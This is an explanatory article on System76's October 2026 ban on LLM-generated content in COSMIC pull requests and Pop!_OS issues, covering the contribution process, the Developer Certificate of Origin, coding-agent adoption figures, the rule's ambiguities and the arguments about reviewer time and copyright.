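# COSMIC's ban on LLM-generated content in pull requests

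## COSMIC and how outside code gets into it

System76, an American computer maker, develops COSMIC, desktop software for Linux. People propose changes to its code through pull requests, which the project reviews and accepts or refuses. In October 2026 System76 stopped accepting pull requests that contain the output of a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text and code on request. According to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* (2026), contributors must now confirm that their code, comments and descriptions are free of LLM-generated content, and Jeremy Soller of System76 gave the extra review work as the main reason for the ban.

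System76 has sold computers with Linux preinstalled since 2005. Its range runs from laptops to servers, and buyers choose between two Linux distributions, which are complete operating systems that combine the Linux kernel with the programs a user needs. The British company Canonical develops one of them, Ubuntu. System76 builds the other, Pop!_OS, on top of Ubuntu and first released it in October 2017. Pop!_OS is free and runs on most PCs, including those from other manufacturers.

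COSMIC is the desktop environment of Pop!_OS. It includes the windows, panels and settings that a user sees, and everyday programs such as a file manager and a terminal. The name first appeared in June 2021 on a modified version of GNOME, one of the main Linux desktops. Later that year System76 announced that it would write its own desktop from scratch in the programming language Rust. It cited the limits of GNOME extensions and disagreements with GNOME's developers about how a desktop should work. The first test version followed in August 2024, and the first stable release came with Pop!_OS 24.04 on 11 December 2025. The latest version is 1.12, which Linuxiac's *COSMIC Desktop 1.12 Released with Constellations Theme Bundles* (2026) covered on 1 December 2026.

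COSMIC is open source, so anyone may read, change and share the code under the terms of its licences. The applications are licensed under GPLv3 and the libraries (code that the applications share) under MPL-2.0, according to OpenNET's *Выпуск среды рабочего стола COSMIC 1.12.0* (2026). Both licences require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish source code, for the whole program under the GPL but only for the changed files under the MPL. Fedora, Arch Linux and several other distributions also offer COSMIC, so its users include many people who have never bought a System76 computer.

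### One pull request from start to finish

Suppose one of those users notices that COSMIC Files, the file manager, sorts names with accented letters in the wrong order, and decides to fix it. They are a first-time contributor, meaning that COSMIC has never merged (accepted into its code) any of their work.

Outside contributors begin by finding the right repository, or store of code. System76 keeps COSMIC on GitHub, where the project's introductory page, *COSMIC Desktop*, lists 31 repositories, including one for the file manager and another for the panel. Before the ban, the contribution guide for Pop!_OS advised people planning a large feature to first open an issue, which is a public discussion thread. According to the guide, work was most likely to be accepted if people had already agreed on whether and how to build the feature. A fix for a sorting bug is small enough to skip that step.

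The contributor then makes a personal copy of the repository, known as a fork, and downloads it. To build the program, they need the Rust compiler and a fair number of system libraries, and setting these up can take a newcomer longer than the fix. They find the function that compares file names, change it, build the program and test it on a folder of awkwardly named files. Then they send the change to their fork and open a pull request.

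GitHub then shows the contributor the pull request template, a form with statements to confirm. Besides making the declaration about LLMs, the contributor confirms that they understand the change, have tested it and can respond to review. They also certify their work under the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short legal statement. Linuxiac reports that the project may close a pull request that lacks the LLM declaration.

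A maintainer, who has authority to review and merge changes and looks after the code afterwards, then reads the description and the change itself, line by line. They check whether the bug is real, whether the fix addresses the cause or only hides the symptom in the one folder the contributor tried, and whether it will slow down a directory with fifty thousand files. They also check whether a library that COSMIC already uses does the same job. The maintainer writes comments and the contributor revises. This may happen several times, or the exchange may stall because somebody stops answering. In the end the maintainer merges the pull request or closes it. If they close it, COSMIC gains no code, though the maintainer has still used time reviewing it.

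Merging code starts a longer commitment to maintain it. Pop!_OS typically receives updates to single components before System76 bundles them into a numbered COSMIC release, so a stranger's sorting code can reach the company's own customers first. System76 plans to support Pop!_OS 24.04 until 2029. If the underlying toolkit changes before then, someone has to adapt the sorting code. If the code fails on Vietnamese file names two years from now, someone has to work out what the contributor intended. The contributor may help but has no obligation to.

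An LLM makes almost everything the contributor does easier. It can find the sorting function in code the contributor has never read, write the fix and its tests, and write the description. It can also draft replies to the maintainer's comments, whereas a fluent reply used to be decent evidence that the contributor had understood the question. Testing gets only partly easier, because a program can compile the code and run automated checks, but testing for a fault that appears only with a particular graphics card still requires somebody who has the card.

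An LLM saves the maintainer less work than it saves the contributor. It can summarise a change or point to likely mistakes, and it may well help with repairs later. But the maintainer still has to decide whether COSMIC should have the feature, and System76 is still responsible for the code once it ships. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, a study of the AI rules of popular open-source projects, write that reviewer attention is scarce and that projects expect contributors to put in their own effort in return. When a fix took an evening to write, the time required limited the number of submissions. Nothing similar limits a contributor who can produce a plausible change in minutes, while the number of maintainers stays the same.

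### The Developer Certificate of Origin

Most of the template concerns the quality of the work, but the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) concerns the contributor's right to submit it. Linux kernel developers adopted the DCO in 2004, after the SCO Group, a software company, alleged in court that Linux contained code copied from Unix. The developers wanted a record of who had vouched for each piece of code.

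The text is short enough to read in a minute. The contributor certifies that at least one of these statements is true:

- they wrote the contribution, wholly or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- they based it on earlier work which, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence that lets them submit the result;
- they received it from someone who certified one of these same statements, and they have not changed it.

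Contributors also accept that the project will indefinitely keep a public record of their contribution and sign-off. In many projects, the sign-off is a line at the end of each commit (a saved set of changes) with the contributor's name and email address.

Usually nobody checks the claim when the contributor makes it. It is useful because an identifiable person made it, so a project facing a copyright complaint can show where the code came from and that it accepted the code in good faith. This assumes that the person signing knows the code's origin, and people disagree about whether anyone can truthfully sign the certificate for LLM output.

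Many company-led projects use a contributor licence agreement, which gives the company wider rights over outside code than the DCO does and often lets it issue that code under a different licence later. Under the DCO alone, contributors keep their copyright, and System76 receives their code on the same open-source terms as everybody else. System76 therefore could not turn a GPL application into a closed product unless the outside contributors agreed or it rewrote their code.

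### What a company gains and risks by taking outside code

Pop!_OS is less of a community project than many distributions. System76 does most of the maintenance and decides the direction, and its hardware sales help to pay for the work. Outside code is therefore useful to the company, but the project could survive without it.

The usefulness is real, though. Outsiders own hardware that System76 does not sell, and they run COSMIC on distributions that its staff may rarely touch. They find faults there that the company would otherwise learn about late. Some of the packaging happens outside too: the installation instructions for Gentoo, a distribution that its users largely compile themselves, point to a repository in an individual's account. And a few first-time contributors stay. A clumsy first patch can be worth an hour of a maintainer's patience if its author is reviewing other people's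 patches a year later, and this prospect is a large part of why projects put up with clumsy first patches at all. (Translators have a separate route. They work through the website Weblate, so helping with the Danish menus does not require opening a pull request by hand.)

However, outside pull requests take employees' time away from the company's own plans, which may not include what the contributor has built. System76 also sells computers that run COSMIC. If an outside change breaks the file manager, customers complain to System76's support staff, and the company would also have to deal with any security hole or copied code. A company in this position loses less by turning away outside code than a volunteer project does, but it would still lose bug fixes and perhaps some future employees.

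### How common coding agents are

The contributor in the sorting example might have asked a chatbot for a function and pasted it in. By 2026 they could also hand the whole job to a coding agent, an LLM set up to edit files, run programs and finish a software task with little supervision. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop. The model receives the task and proposes an action, such as searching the code or running the tests. The surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete. Some agents then write the pull request too. A user can approve every action, or give the agent a bug report and come back to a finished submission.

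Hora and his two co-authors estimate that close to 30 percent of all GitHub projects, and 76 percent of new ones, used coding agents in early 2026. Both figures are the upper ends of ranges and come from earlier work by a team that includes all three of them.

The overall figure comes from *Agentic Much?*, which examined 128,018 GitHub projects as of 21 February 2026. The team looked for agents' configuration and instruction files, commits that name an agent as author or co-author, and pull requests from agents' accounts. Configuration or instruction files turned up in 12.08 percent of the projects. Of the remainder, 11.51 percent had commits naming an agent, which brings the total to 22.20 percent. The high estimate, which allows for agent use that leaves no trace, is 28.66 percent.

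*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025. Agent files, or references to them, appeared in 7,680 projects, and another 1,510 had only marked commits, for a total of 9,190 projects, or 71.83 percent. But only 73.23 percent of the 7,680 projects had marked commits, so commits don't reveal all agent use. The high estimate assumes that they miss the same share of agent use in projects without agent files. The 1,510 projects would then represent about 2,062, raising the total to 76.15 percent. The assumption could be wrong in either direction, but the two estimates are close enough that it makes little difference.

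The 76 percent figure for new projects hardly applies to COSMIC, which has been in development since 2021 and belongs with the older group. The new projects have fewer contributors, and a large share of them are tools for AI agents. For the older projects, a rerun in early April 2026 gave 26.46 to 32.89 percent. That range counts any project in which an agent has left a trace, even a single commit by one of the project's own developers. It does not measure the share of pull requests from strangers that are LLM-written, which would matter much more to a maintainer at System76.

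The upward trend is less ambiguous. The same group's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put the share of GitHub projects with agent traces at 15 to 19 percent in mid-October 2025, so the estimates rose by more than half in under six months. Newer projects also use agents more heavily. Among projects with traces, agents contributed to more than a fifth of all commits in about 41 percent of new projects, compared with 21 percent of older ones. Rust, the language COSMIC is written in, is the most over-represented programming language among new adopters compared with old ones.

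## What the October 2026 rule requires

System76 wrote the ban into the pull request template in cosmic-epoch, the repository that ties COSMIC's components together. Linuxiac reported the new wording on 2 October 2026. The template includes a declaration about LLMs and four other confirmations, which cover understanding, review feedback, testing and the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO).

### No LLM-generated content

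Pixel Magazine's *COSMIC proíbe código de IA enquanto GNOME discute relatórios* (2026) reproduces the LLM statement, which it takes from the news site The Register. The contributor declares that they have not included "any LLM (also known as AI) generated content in this PR" (pull request), with code, comments and descriptions given as examples.

The list of examples follows the word "including", so it may be incomplete. Documentation, commit messages and button text are also content in a pull request. Pixel Magazine says the rule bars documentation, although the quoted sentence does not mention it.

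"Comments" could mean only the notes programmers write in source code to explain it, or it could also include what people post under a pull request. If the word covers only the notes in the code, a contributor could let an LLM answer the reviewer's questions. System76's parallel rule for Pop!_OS uses the same three words about issues, which often contain no code, so the wider meaning seems more natural. But contributors make the declaration when they open the pull request, before anyone has asked them anything.

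"Generated" is harder to define. *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (Gloor, 2026) quotes the policies of several distributions, some of which use broader terms. Gentoo bans content created "with the assistance of" AI language tools. Nura, a system for phones formerly known as postmarketOS, bans contributions that generative AI created "fully or in part". A contributor who asks a chatbot to explain an algorithm and then writes code from the explanation may have broken Gentoo's policy, but that code contains none of the LLM-generated content that COSMIC bans.

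The rule is harder to apply to work that combines human and LLM writing. Suppose the person fixing the file-sorting bug has an LLM draft the function and then rewrites it. The declaration is false if any of the LLM's lines remain, but the wording is unclear about whether it is also false if only the structure remains.

System76 plainly uses "LLM" and "AI" as synonyms in the phrase "also known as AI", although LLMs are only one kind of AI. A contributor would therefore have a weak argument that an icon from an image generator is exempt because it is not LLM output.

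### The other confirmations

Even with LLM-generated code banned, requiring contributors to confirm that they understand their change helps guard against older habits. People usually understand what they wrote themselves, but they also copy answers from forums, borrow from other programs, or adjust a number until the fault goes away.

Contributors promise to answer review feedback after they submit. If a maintainer asks why the sorting function converts every name to lower case, the contributor should be able to explain. The testing requirement is looser, at least as Linuxiac summarises it, because how much testing is reasonable depends on the change. Trying the sorting fix on a folder of awkward file names may be enough, while a change to how COSMIC draws windows needs much more testing.

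A pull request can satisfy the DCO without satisfying the LLM declaration, and vice versa. The first option in the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin* covers work that the contributor wrote at least in part, and does not mention tools. Someone who wrote a function with a coding agent might therefore sign the DCO in good faith, even if a lawyer might question whether the code qualifies, but could not make the LLM declaration. Someone who copied forty lines by hand from a proprietary program could truthfully make the LLM declaration but could not certify the code under the DCO.

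COSMIC's template asks for the DCO certification once, for the whole pull request, whereas many projects collect it with each commit.

The project "may" close a pull request that lacks the LLM confirmation, so a maintainer could either close it without reading the code or ask a contributor who overlooked the form to complete it. Linuxiac mentions no penalty beyond closure. Chimera Linux, another distribution on Gloor's list, bars people from contributing again if it finds that they used LLMs.

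The project relies on the contributor's word that a pull request contains no LLM-generated content. Linebender, a group of open-source projects that accepts some LLM-generated content, asks contributors not to volunteer such statements because it considers them redundant and unverifiable. The redundancy objection doesn't apply very well to COSMIC. Linebender expects people to disclose LLM use, so silence already implies that there was none. COSMIC's declaration also tells newcomers about the ban when they submit, which a separate contribution guide might not do.

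### What the rule replaced

COSMIC's earlier rule required contributors to disclose AI-generated code and understand what they submitted, Linuxiac reports. The person fixing the sorting bug could ask an agent for the function, read it, test it and submit it with a note saying where it came from. The maintainer could then decide how closely to review it. Since October, that note has been a reason to close the pull request.

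The new rule also covers more kinds of text. The earlier requirement, as Linuxiac describes it, concerned code, so a contributor who wrote a fix by hand and had a chatbot write the description would have had nothing to disclose. Under the new rule, that description alone is a violation.

Disclosing LLM use did not guarantee that a pull request would be accepted, however. In August 2026, someone Linuxiac calls "contributor Jacob Gkau" said COSMIC was already rejecting most large LLM-written pull requests, especially those that raised concerns about copyright or maintainability. The surname looks like a misread username, since the account jacobgkau on Debian's code-hosting site belongs to Jacob Kauffmann, whose profile says he is a Quality Assurance Engineer at System76.

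The remark therefore almost certainly came from an employee who tests the company's software, which makes it better evidence of COSMIC's practice than an outsider's impression. But it is informal, has no count to support it, and concerns large submissions. For those, the October rule mostly put existing practice in writing. The rule probably changed more for small pull requests, since a contributor could previously disclose a ten-line LLM-written fix and have some hope of seeing it merged.

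### Pop!_OS and bug reports

OpenNET's *Проекты Pop!_OS и COSMIC запретили приём изменений, созданных через AI* (2026) reported on 3 October that System76 had changed the contribution agreement for Pop!_OS as well. Under the resulting rule, which Gloor quotes, LLM-generated content "may not be contributed in issues or PRs to Pop!_OS projects". The rule gives the same examples: code, comments and descriptions.

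The important addition is issues, where many people report bugs or request features without ever writing code. The COSMIC declaration covers only "this PR", so on its own it would not stop someone from posting an LLM-written bug report about COSMIC Files. But it is reasonable to treat COSMIC's repositories as Pop!_OS projects, because COSMIC is the desktop of Pop!_OS and System76 keeps the repositories in the pop-os account on GitHub. OpenNET describes the restriction on issues as applying to both COSMIC and Pop!_OS.

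A bug report can be useful even if nobody wants its author's code. *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), a post on the GNOME project's blog site, gives an example from June, before System76 adopted its rule. An LLM found a memory leak in code that handles encrypted connections. When one function call fails, the program returns early without releasing an object it created or reserved, so the memory stays occupied. The LLM's report named the file and the four relevant lines, which would let a maintainer check the claim quickly.

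The post says that pasting that report into an issue would clearly violate a ban on AI-generated content, and it would violate the Pop!_OS rule too. The post also raises the possibility that the reporter could rephrase the finding. The Pop!_OS rule covers generated content, so a person who checks the leak and describes it in their own words complies, even if an LLM found the bug and the maintainer learns much the same thing as from the pasted report.

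### The note that System76 deleted

The rules at first included a note that people could use AI for research, testing and similar tasks. OpenNET reports that System76 then removed the note, which was gone by the evening of 3 October, Moscow time. The deletion OpenNET links to is in the Pop!_OS repository, so the note may never have appeared in COSMIC's own template.

The remaining text does not support reading the deletion as a ban on research with AI, because the rule restricts what people put into issues and pull requests. If someone asks an LLM where COSMIC Files compares names and then writes the fix themselves, they have put no generated text into either. System76 would need wording closer to Gentoo's to forbid this.

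The deletion does not show that System76 approves of such uses either. Contributors can no longer point to a sentence permitting them if a maintainer objects. Pixel Magazine wrote on 8 October that using AI to learn, try out solutions or hunt for bugs was acceptable. That is a fair inference from the declaration, but Pixel Magazine does not attribute it to System76, which had already removed its own statement to that effect.

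OpenNET gives no reason for the removal. System76 may have thought the note unnecessary, or may have worried that people would interpret it too broadly. "Testing" in particular could mean either asking an LLM to suggest ways a fix might fail or having it write test code to submit with the fix. With the note gone, contributors can't cite it to justify submitting LLM-written tests.

### The exception for cosmic-flatpak

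The ban does not apply in the same way to cosmic-flatpak, a repository that outside developers use to distribute add-ons for COSMIC. Flatpak is a format for packaging Linux programs to run in a sandbox, which limits their access to the rest of the computer. Many of the add-ons are applets, small programs such as a weather display in the panel. Pop!_OS's *COSMIC Flatpak Repository* describes the collection as a place for applets and other packages that do not suit Flathub, the main public store for Flatpak programs. Developers of full applications should try Flathub first.

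To list an applet, a developer submits a manifest, a file that specifies where the build system can find the applet's source code, how to build it and what access it needs, such as to the network or the user's home folder. The code itself stays in the developer's own repository, so System76's reviewers look mainly at the sandbox settings. They might ask why a clock applet needs to read every document on the computer, but they do not review its code as they would a change to COSMIC Files.

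System76 could make this exception without giving up much of what it wanted from the ban, because its staff don't have to read the applet's code or repair it later. Users can install an LLM-written applet from the COSMIC Store, the desktop's app catalogue, and run it beside a panel that is now closed to LLM-written contributions. The sandbox limits the harm a bad applet can do, but an applet with permission to read files and use the network could still misuse both.

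The exception applies only to the repository, so it would not cover the applet's code elsewhere. If the developer later proposed adding the same code to COSMIC's panel, they would have to open an ordinary pull request and make the declaration.

### Six cases

The table applies the rule's wording to six situations. The answers are interpretations, and System76 could apply the rule more leniently or more strictly.

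| Case | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent writes a function | Barred | The function is LLM-generated code, even if the contributor has read and tested it. |
| An editor autocompletes one line | Barred if an LLM supplied the line | The declaration has no minimum length. |
| An LLM translates the contributor's description into English | Unclear | The contributor supplied the meaning, but the LLM produced the English sentences. |
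| An LLM finds a bug and the contributor fixes it by hand | Allowed | The LLM's output does not appear in the pull request. |
| An LLM writes tests for the change | Barred if the contributor submits them | Tests are code. |
| A developer submits an LLM-written applet to cosmic-flatpak | Allowed | System76 makes an exception for this repository. |

The strict reading seems most awkward for autocompletion. Editors have long completed names and function calls by analysing the program without an LLM, and the rule does not cover that. Newer editors also suggest whole lines from an LLM, and a programmer may not know which kind of suggestion they are accepting. The GNOME Extensions site refuses AI-generated extensions but allows aids such as autocompletion if a person reviews and writes the final result, according to Pixel Magazine. GCC, a widely used compiler, bars only "significant" AI-generated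 changes, according to an OpenNET headline. COSMIC's declaration has no such allowance, so accepting one line from an LLM makes it false. A maintainer seems unlikely to notice half a line, or to pursue the matter.

It is unclear whether the rule bans LLM-translated descriptions. A contributor who writes in Portuguese and has an LLM translate the text into English has done the explaining themselves. Linebender refuses AI-generated descriptions but accepts translations if the contributor discloses them. COSMIC's wording doesn't make this distinction, so a maintainer who reads it literally could close the pull request. Writing in rough English would be safer for the contributor, though the maintainer may take longer to understand it.

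Translators who work on COSMIC's menus through Weblate do not have to see the pull request template. If a volunteer uses an LLM to translate the menus into Danish, the text ends up in COSMIC without the volunteer having made a declaration. The reported wording does not make clear whether this breaks the rule.

A contributor may fix a bug that an LLM found, but the pull request cannot include LLM-generated code or the LLM's explanation of the bug.

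A similar limit applies to tests. A contributor may have an LLM write a script that creates a thousand oddly named files, run it locally and delete it, because nothing generated reaches COSMIC. But the contributor must also confirm that they tested the change, and it is debatable whether they did if an agent ran the script and reported no problems.

### Staff, older code and later changes

The quoted wording does not exempt System76's own employees, so an employee who opens a pull request through the same template would have to make the same declaration. However, Jeremy Soller's stated reason for the rule concerned first-time contributors, and OpenNET reports that System76 wanted to focus its reviewing on core contributors and experienced developers. Neither Linuxiac nor OpenNET reports a company statement on whether staff may use LLMs for COSMIC code. On GitHub, people with write access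 can also add commits without opening a pull request or seeing the form, unless the project's settings prevent it.

The declaration does not cover code that maintainers merged before October, including any LLM-generated code that contributors disclosed under the earlier rule. It also does not cover software that System76 takes from other projects. Pop!_OS runs on the Linux kernel, for instance, and Gloor points out that the kernel contains AI-assisted code. The rule therefore limits what System76 accepts into its own projects from now on, but does not guarantee that all the software on a user's computer is free of LLM-generated code.

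Gloor first published the list of distributions with AI bans on 23 September 2026, before System76 acted. After rechecking the policies on 30 November, Gloor added Pop!_OS, quoting a flat ban on LLM-generated content in issues and pull requests.

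## The case for a ban to save reviewers' time

### System76's reasons

According to Linuxiac, Jeremy Soller explained the ban by saying that maintainers had seen more submissions from first-time contributors using LLMs, and that many of these were unplanned and rarely accepted. That fits a post on COSMIC's Reddit forum, cited by OpenNET, which expressed a wish to keep reviewing time for core contributors and experienced developers.

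"Unplanned" probably means that nobody had discussed the change with the project first. The Pop!_OS guide used to advise discussing large features beforehand. If COSMIC doesn't want a feature, the quality of the code doesn't matter.

Neither account includes figures, so it is hard to say how large the problem was. Soller was in a position to know, and a company has little reason to invent a complaint about code it receives for free. But "rarely accepted" could mean one pull request in five or one in fifty, and the case for a ban is much stronger if it means one in fifty.

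People who support AI can still favor a ban to save reviewers' time. Linuxiac describes COSMIC's policy as a way to keep reviewing manageable, and maintainers of some AI projects have also struggled to handle outside pull requests. The maintainers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped accepting all unsolicited pull requests, according to an announcement quoted in a discussion that the user dries opened on the site of Drupal, a system for building websites. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of AI policies, lists awesome-claude-skills, a collection of resources for users of Anthropic's Claude. Its maintainers refuse explicitly AI-generated pull requests because so many were arriving.

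### Cheap to write, slow to review

An LLM saves the contributor more work than it saves the maintainer. Linebender's rule of thumb for this imbalance is that people shouldn't ask others to read something that would take longer to read than it took to create.

Reviewing stays slow partly because LLM-written code tends to look right. The maintainers of Servo, a web browser engine, adopted their own ban partly because they had found that LLMs make it easy to produce large amounts of plausible-looking code that the contributor does not understand and often has not tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to the *AI Policy* of Asterisk, a telephone system, a human's mistakes tend to be easier to spot and reason about than an LLM's.

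Maintainers could use LLMs to review as well, but this can save less time than expected. One developer in the Drupal discussion said that an AI review tool had caught some nasty bugs and that even the team's sceptics were happy with it, but the team used it as a first pass before a human reviewer. Another participant, who posts as catch, gave the example of an LLM that works out who deserves credit for a change and is right 60 percent of the time. Catch said this would save no time, because somebody would still have to check every answer to find the wrong 40 percent. The same holds for code review whenever a maintainer can't tell which of the tool's results to trust.

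Maintainers can also no longer assume that a working patch from a stranger took an evening's effort, which used to suggest that the person might well come back. Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind the programming language Zig, bases the case for Zig's ban on LLM-written contributions on this point. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026) describes reviewing a first pull request as a bet on its author. Maintainers could often write the change themselves with less effort, so the project usually loses time on the first submission and hopes to gain it back on later ones. One successful bet was on Frank Denis, whose work on Zig's cryptography code Cro considers invaluable.

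An LLM-written patch is a poor basis for such a bet, because almost anyone could have sent it. Cro accepts that somebody who uses LLMs could be a good contributor, but thinks it irrational to bet on them while Zig has a huge pool of newcomers without that risk. This argument works only for a project with more willing newcomers than it can coach. Cro describes Zig as such a project, but it is less clear that COSMIC is one.

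The two bans also have different purposes. Zig's team wants to keep time for coaching newcomers, whereas System76 wants to spend more of its time on people it already knows. System76 can use Cro's argument only to the extent that it still properly reviews code that newcomers write themselves.

Finally, a maintainer can use the same tools as the contributor. Discussing Zig's ban, Willison (2026) relayed the question of why a maintainer should review a pull request written mostly by an LLM instead of giving the problem to their own LLM. Asterisk's maintainers say that when submitters show little engagement with their pull requests, reviewers with AI tools could generate the code more efficiently themselves, and the submitters would help more by researching and reporting the issue. The Codex maintainers found that reviewing, correcting and integrating outside work often took more effort than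 making the same fix directly. They now ask outsiders for things like bug reports and root-cause analysis.

This argument overstates the saving a little, since maintainers have to check their own LLM's output too. But they avoid the correspondence, because they can correct a misunderstanding at once instead of waiting a week for a stranger to reply. The argument also fails when the contributor has something the maintainer lacks, such as the only laptop on which the fault appears. Then the testing is worth more than the code, although the contributor could describe the tests in a bug report.

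### An invented example

The argument that a ban saves reviewers' time depends on what share of LLM-written pull requests COSMIC would otherwise merge. To use invented figures, suppose the project receives thirty in a month and a maintainer spends 45 minutes on each, or 22.5 hours in all. If it merges 10 percent of them, it gets three changes, with 7.5 hours of maintainer time spent per change. If it merges 80 percent, it gets 24 changes, with about 56 minutes spent per change.

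At a merge rate of 10 percent, reviewers reject nine pull requests for every one they merge. If p is the share merged, they reject (1 − p)/p pull requests for each merged one. The total reviewing time per merged change is therefore the time spent reviewing that change, plus (1 − p)/p times the time spent on each rejection.

| Share merged | Time per rejected request | Review time per merged change |
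|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| 30% | 45 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 50% | 45 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 80% | 45 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 10% | 2 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The last row matters most. If a maintainer can recognise and close a bad pull request in two minutes, a merge rate of 10 percent takes up almost as little reviewing time as a merge rate of 80 percent. A project with this problem could therefore save a lot of time just by rejecting bad pull requests faster.

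Now suppose the ban prevents 18 of the 27 bad requests and one of the three good ones. At 45 minutes per review, the maintainer spends 8.25 hours instead of 22.5 and merges two changes instead of three. COSMIC saves more than 14 hours and loses one fix, which is a good trade if a maintainer could write that fix in an afternoon. But if bad requests took only two minutes each and good ones still took 45, the ban would save 81 minutes, and the lost fix might easily take longer to write.

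Cro describes some bad pull requests that were easy to spot, including code that would not compile and first submissions of ten thousand lines. Others looked fine until reviewers asked questions. Coding agents can now compile code and run the tests before anyone submits it, so the easy rejections should become rarer. That could raise the merge rate, or it could leave maintainers with mostly the failures that take longest to find. Telling which has happened would require measured merge rates and review times.

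The example also leaves out the work of maintaining merged code, and the value of a newcomer who stays.

### Why reviewers object to LLM-written descriptions and replies

The objection to LLM-written pull request descriptions is that they no longer help the reviewer with the rest of the review. A description takes only a minute or two to read, so banning LLM-written ones can't save much reading time.

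An LLM might describe a contributor's fix for the sorting bug in COSMIC Files as replacing one comparison function with another, which the maintainer can already see in the code. The maintainer would find it more useful to know that "Éric" was appearing after "Zoé" and that the contributor had tried the fix on a folder of French names. According to the *AI Policy* of typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, AI-generated descriptions tend to restate the code change nearly word for word and add no value. That project accepts AI help with code but asks contributors to write the summary themselves.

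Replies matter more, because reviewers use them to find out what the contributor knows. Tim Schilling made this argument in March 2026 about Django, a framework for building websites in Python. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Schilling wrote that contributors hurt Django if they use an LLM without understanding the ticket (the report of the problem), the solution or the feedback. In a longer extract, quoted in *Give Django your time and money, not your tokens* (julian, 2026), Schilling argues that before LLMs, people could communicate only what they understood, so reviewers could sense who was learning. An LLM lets a contributor appear to understand, and the reviewer cannot tell whether the understanding is real. Schilling calls this "a facade of a human" and says that talking to one is demoralising.

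LLM-generated contributions can waste reviewers' time as well as lower their morale. Reviewers explain things at length because they expect the contributor to remember and need less help next time. If the contributor pastes the explanation into a chatbot and pastes back the answer, the reviewer is effectively prompting somebody else's LLM, only more slowly. This has happened to Zig's reviewers. Cro recalls contributors who denied using LLMs but whose answers in follow-up discussions made it obvious that they were relaying a model's mistakes.

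Schilling does not go as far as System76, however, and would accept an LLM as "a complementary tool". The argument supports a ban on LLM-written replies much better than a ban on LLM-written code, since people can understand code they did not type. It also gives no obvious reason to refuse LLM translations of a contributor's own ideas. Zig bars LLM translation on its bug tracker but lets people post in their native language, and readers can then use whatever translation tool they like.

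### Meilisearch's rule for outsiders

Meilisearch, a company that makes a search engine with AI features, bans AI-generated content only "in external contributions", according to Open Source Says No, which checked the wording on 11 November 2026. Meilisearch's list of what the ban covers is longer than COSMIC's. It includes tests, documentation and comments on issues, so it settles several points that COSMIC's wording leaves unclear.

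The quoted rule does not restrict Meilisearch's own staff. This exemption makes sense if the purpose is to save review time, though it may look like a double standard. The company knows what its employees are working on and can expect them to fix their code later, but it knows almost nothing about a first-time contributor. Meilisearch also has not applied the ban everywhere. *Contributing*, its guide for one of the integrations that connect other software to the engine, allows AI-assisted code, tests and documentation if the contributor discloses the use of AI.

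If saving review time is the whole purpose, Meilisearch's wording fits it better than COSMIC's, which has no exemption for staff.

### Why ban a tool?

If the problem is unplanned work by newcomers, a ban on LLMs seems an odd way to address it. The rule still allows a newcomer to submit an enormous feature that nobody asked for, as long as they wrote it without an LLM. An experienced contributor who has agreed a small fix with the maintainers can't use an LLM to write even ten lines of it, despite understanding every line. System76 could have restricted unplanned work directly. Codex refuses unsolicited pull requests however the contributor wrote them, and Godot (2026), a game engine project, announced that contributors with three or fewer merged pull requests would need permission for new features.

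A defender of the ban can answer that a formal rule is quick to apply. Rejecting a pull request for poor quality means reading it, explaining what is wrong and perhaps arguing with someone who can keep generating rebuttals with an LLM. Closing one because the declaration is missing takes seconds. A required form can also catch many pull requests. Benjamin (2026), in *PR descriptions being deleted*, reported that maintainers of SymPy, a mathematics library for Python, had closed ten on 22 February because contributors had removed the template.

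But SymPy uses its template to ask contributors to disclose AI use, not to ban it. The speed came from the form, so a disclosure rule can provide it too. A ban saves additional time only when someone admits to using an LLM, because the maintainer can then close the pull request without reviewing it.

The defender has a better reply to the idea that COSMIC could require a written plan before any substantial change. An LLM can write the plan as easily as the code, and maintainers would then have to read both. When somebody proposed detailed specifications for Drupal contributions, catch objected that most contributions are small bug fixes that don't need them, and that such requirements invite more AI slop (low-quality AI output sent in quantity) for people to read. The burden of reading generated text also helps explain why the Pop!_OS rule extends to issues.

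Restricting newcomers directly also holds back those who would have written good code by hand, while a ban on LLMs leaves them free to propose a feature. If most of the bad submissions come from people using LLMs, as Soller's account suggests, LLM use may predict which pull requests will waste time better than a contributor's lack of a record does.

A ban can also save reviewers' time by discouraging people from submitting LLM-generated code. Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, argues that the point of such policies is to shape social norms. On this view, System76 doesn't need to catch every violation, because some people will read the rule and either write the fix themselves or not send one. Cro likewise says that critics of Zig's ban miss its point when they object that nobody can detect LLM use.

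These replies make a reasonable case for a strict rule on strangers' first submissions, but a much weaker one for applying it to experienced contributors, whose work System76 says it wants to spend time reviewing. A defender could reply that one rule for everybody avoids arguments about who counts as experienced, but Godot's threshold of three merged pull requests would avoid most of those arguments too.

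## The case for a ban on legal and ethical grounds

Saving review time gives COSMIC little reason to refuse a ten-line fix that an experienced contributor wrote with an LLM, tested and understands. Some projects would refuse it anyway, because they worry that someone else may own the copyright to the code or that nobody may, or because they object to how companies build and run the models. These objections would remain even if LLMs wrote better code, and they apply to a project's own staff as much as to outside contributors.

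### Gentoo, NetBSD and other early bans

Michał Górny's *AI policy approved* (2024) records that the Gentoo Council voted unanimously for its ban on 14 April 2024. The Council can revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that does not pose "copyright, ethical and quality concerns", so flawless code alone would not be enough. According to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Górny argued that AI companies do not care about copyright infringement and that LLMs are very good at producing plausible nonsense. Górny's ethical complaints included wasted energy, the dismissal and exploitation of IT workers, and spam.

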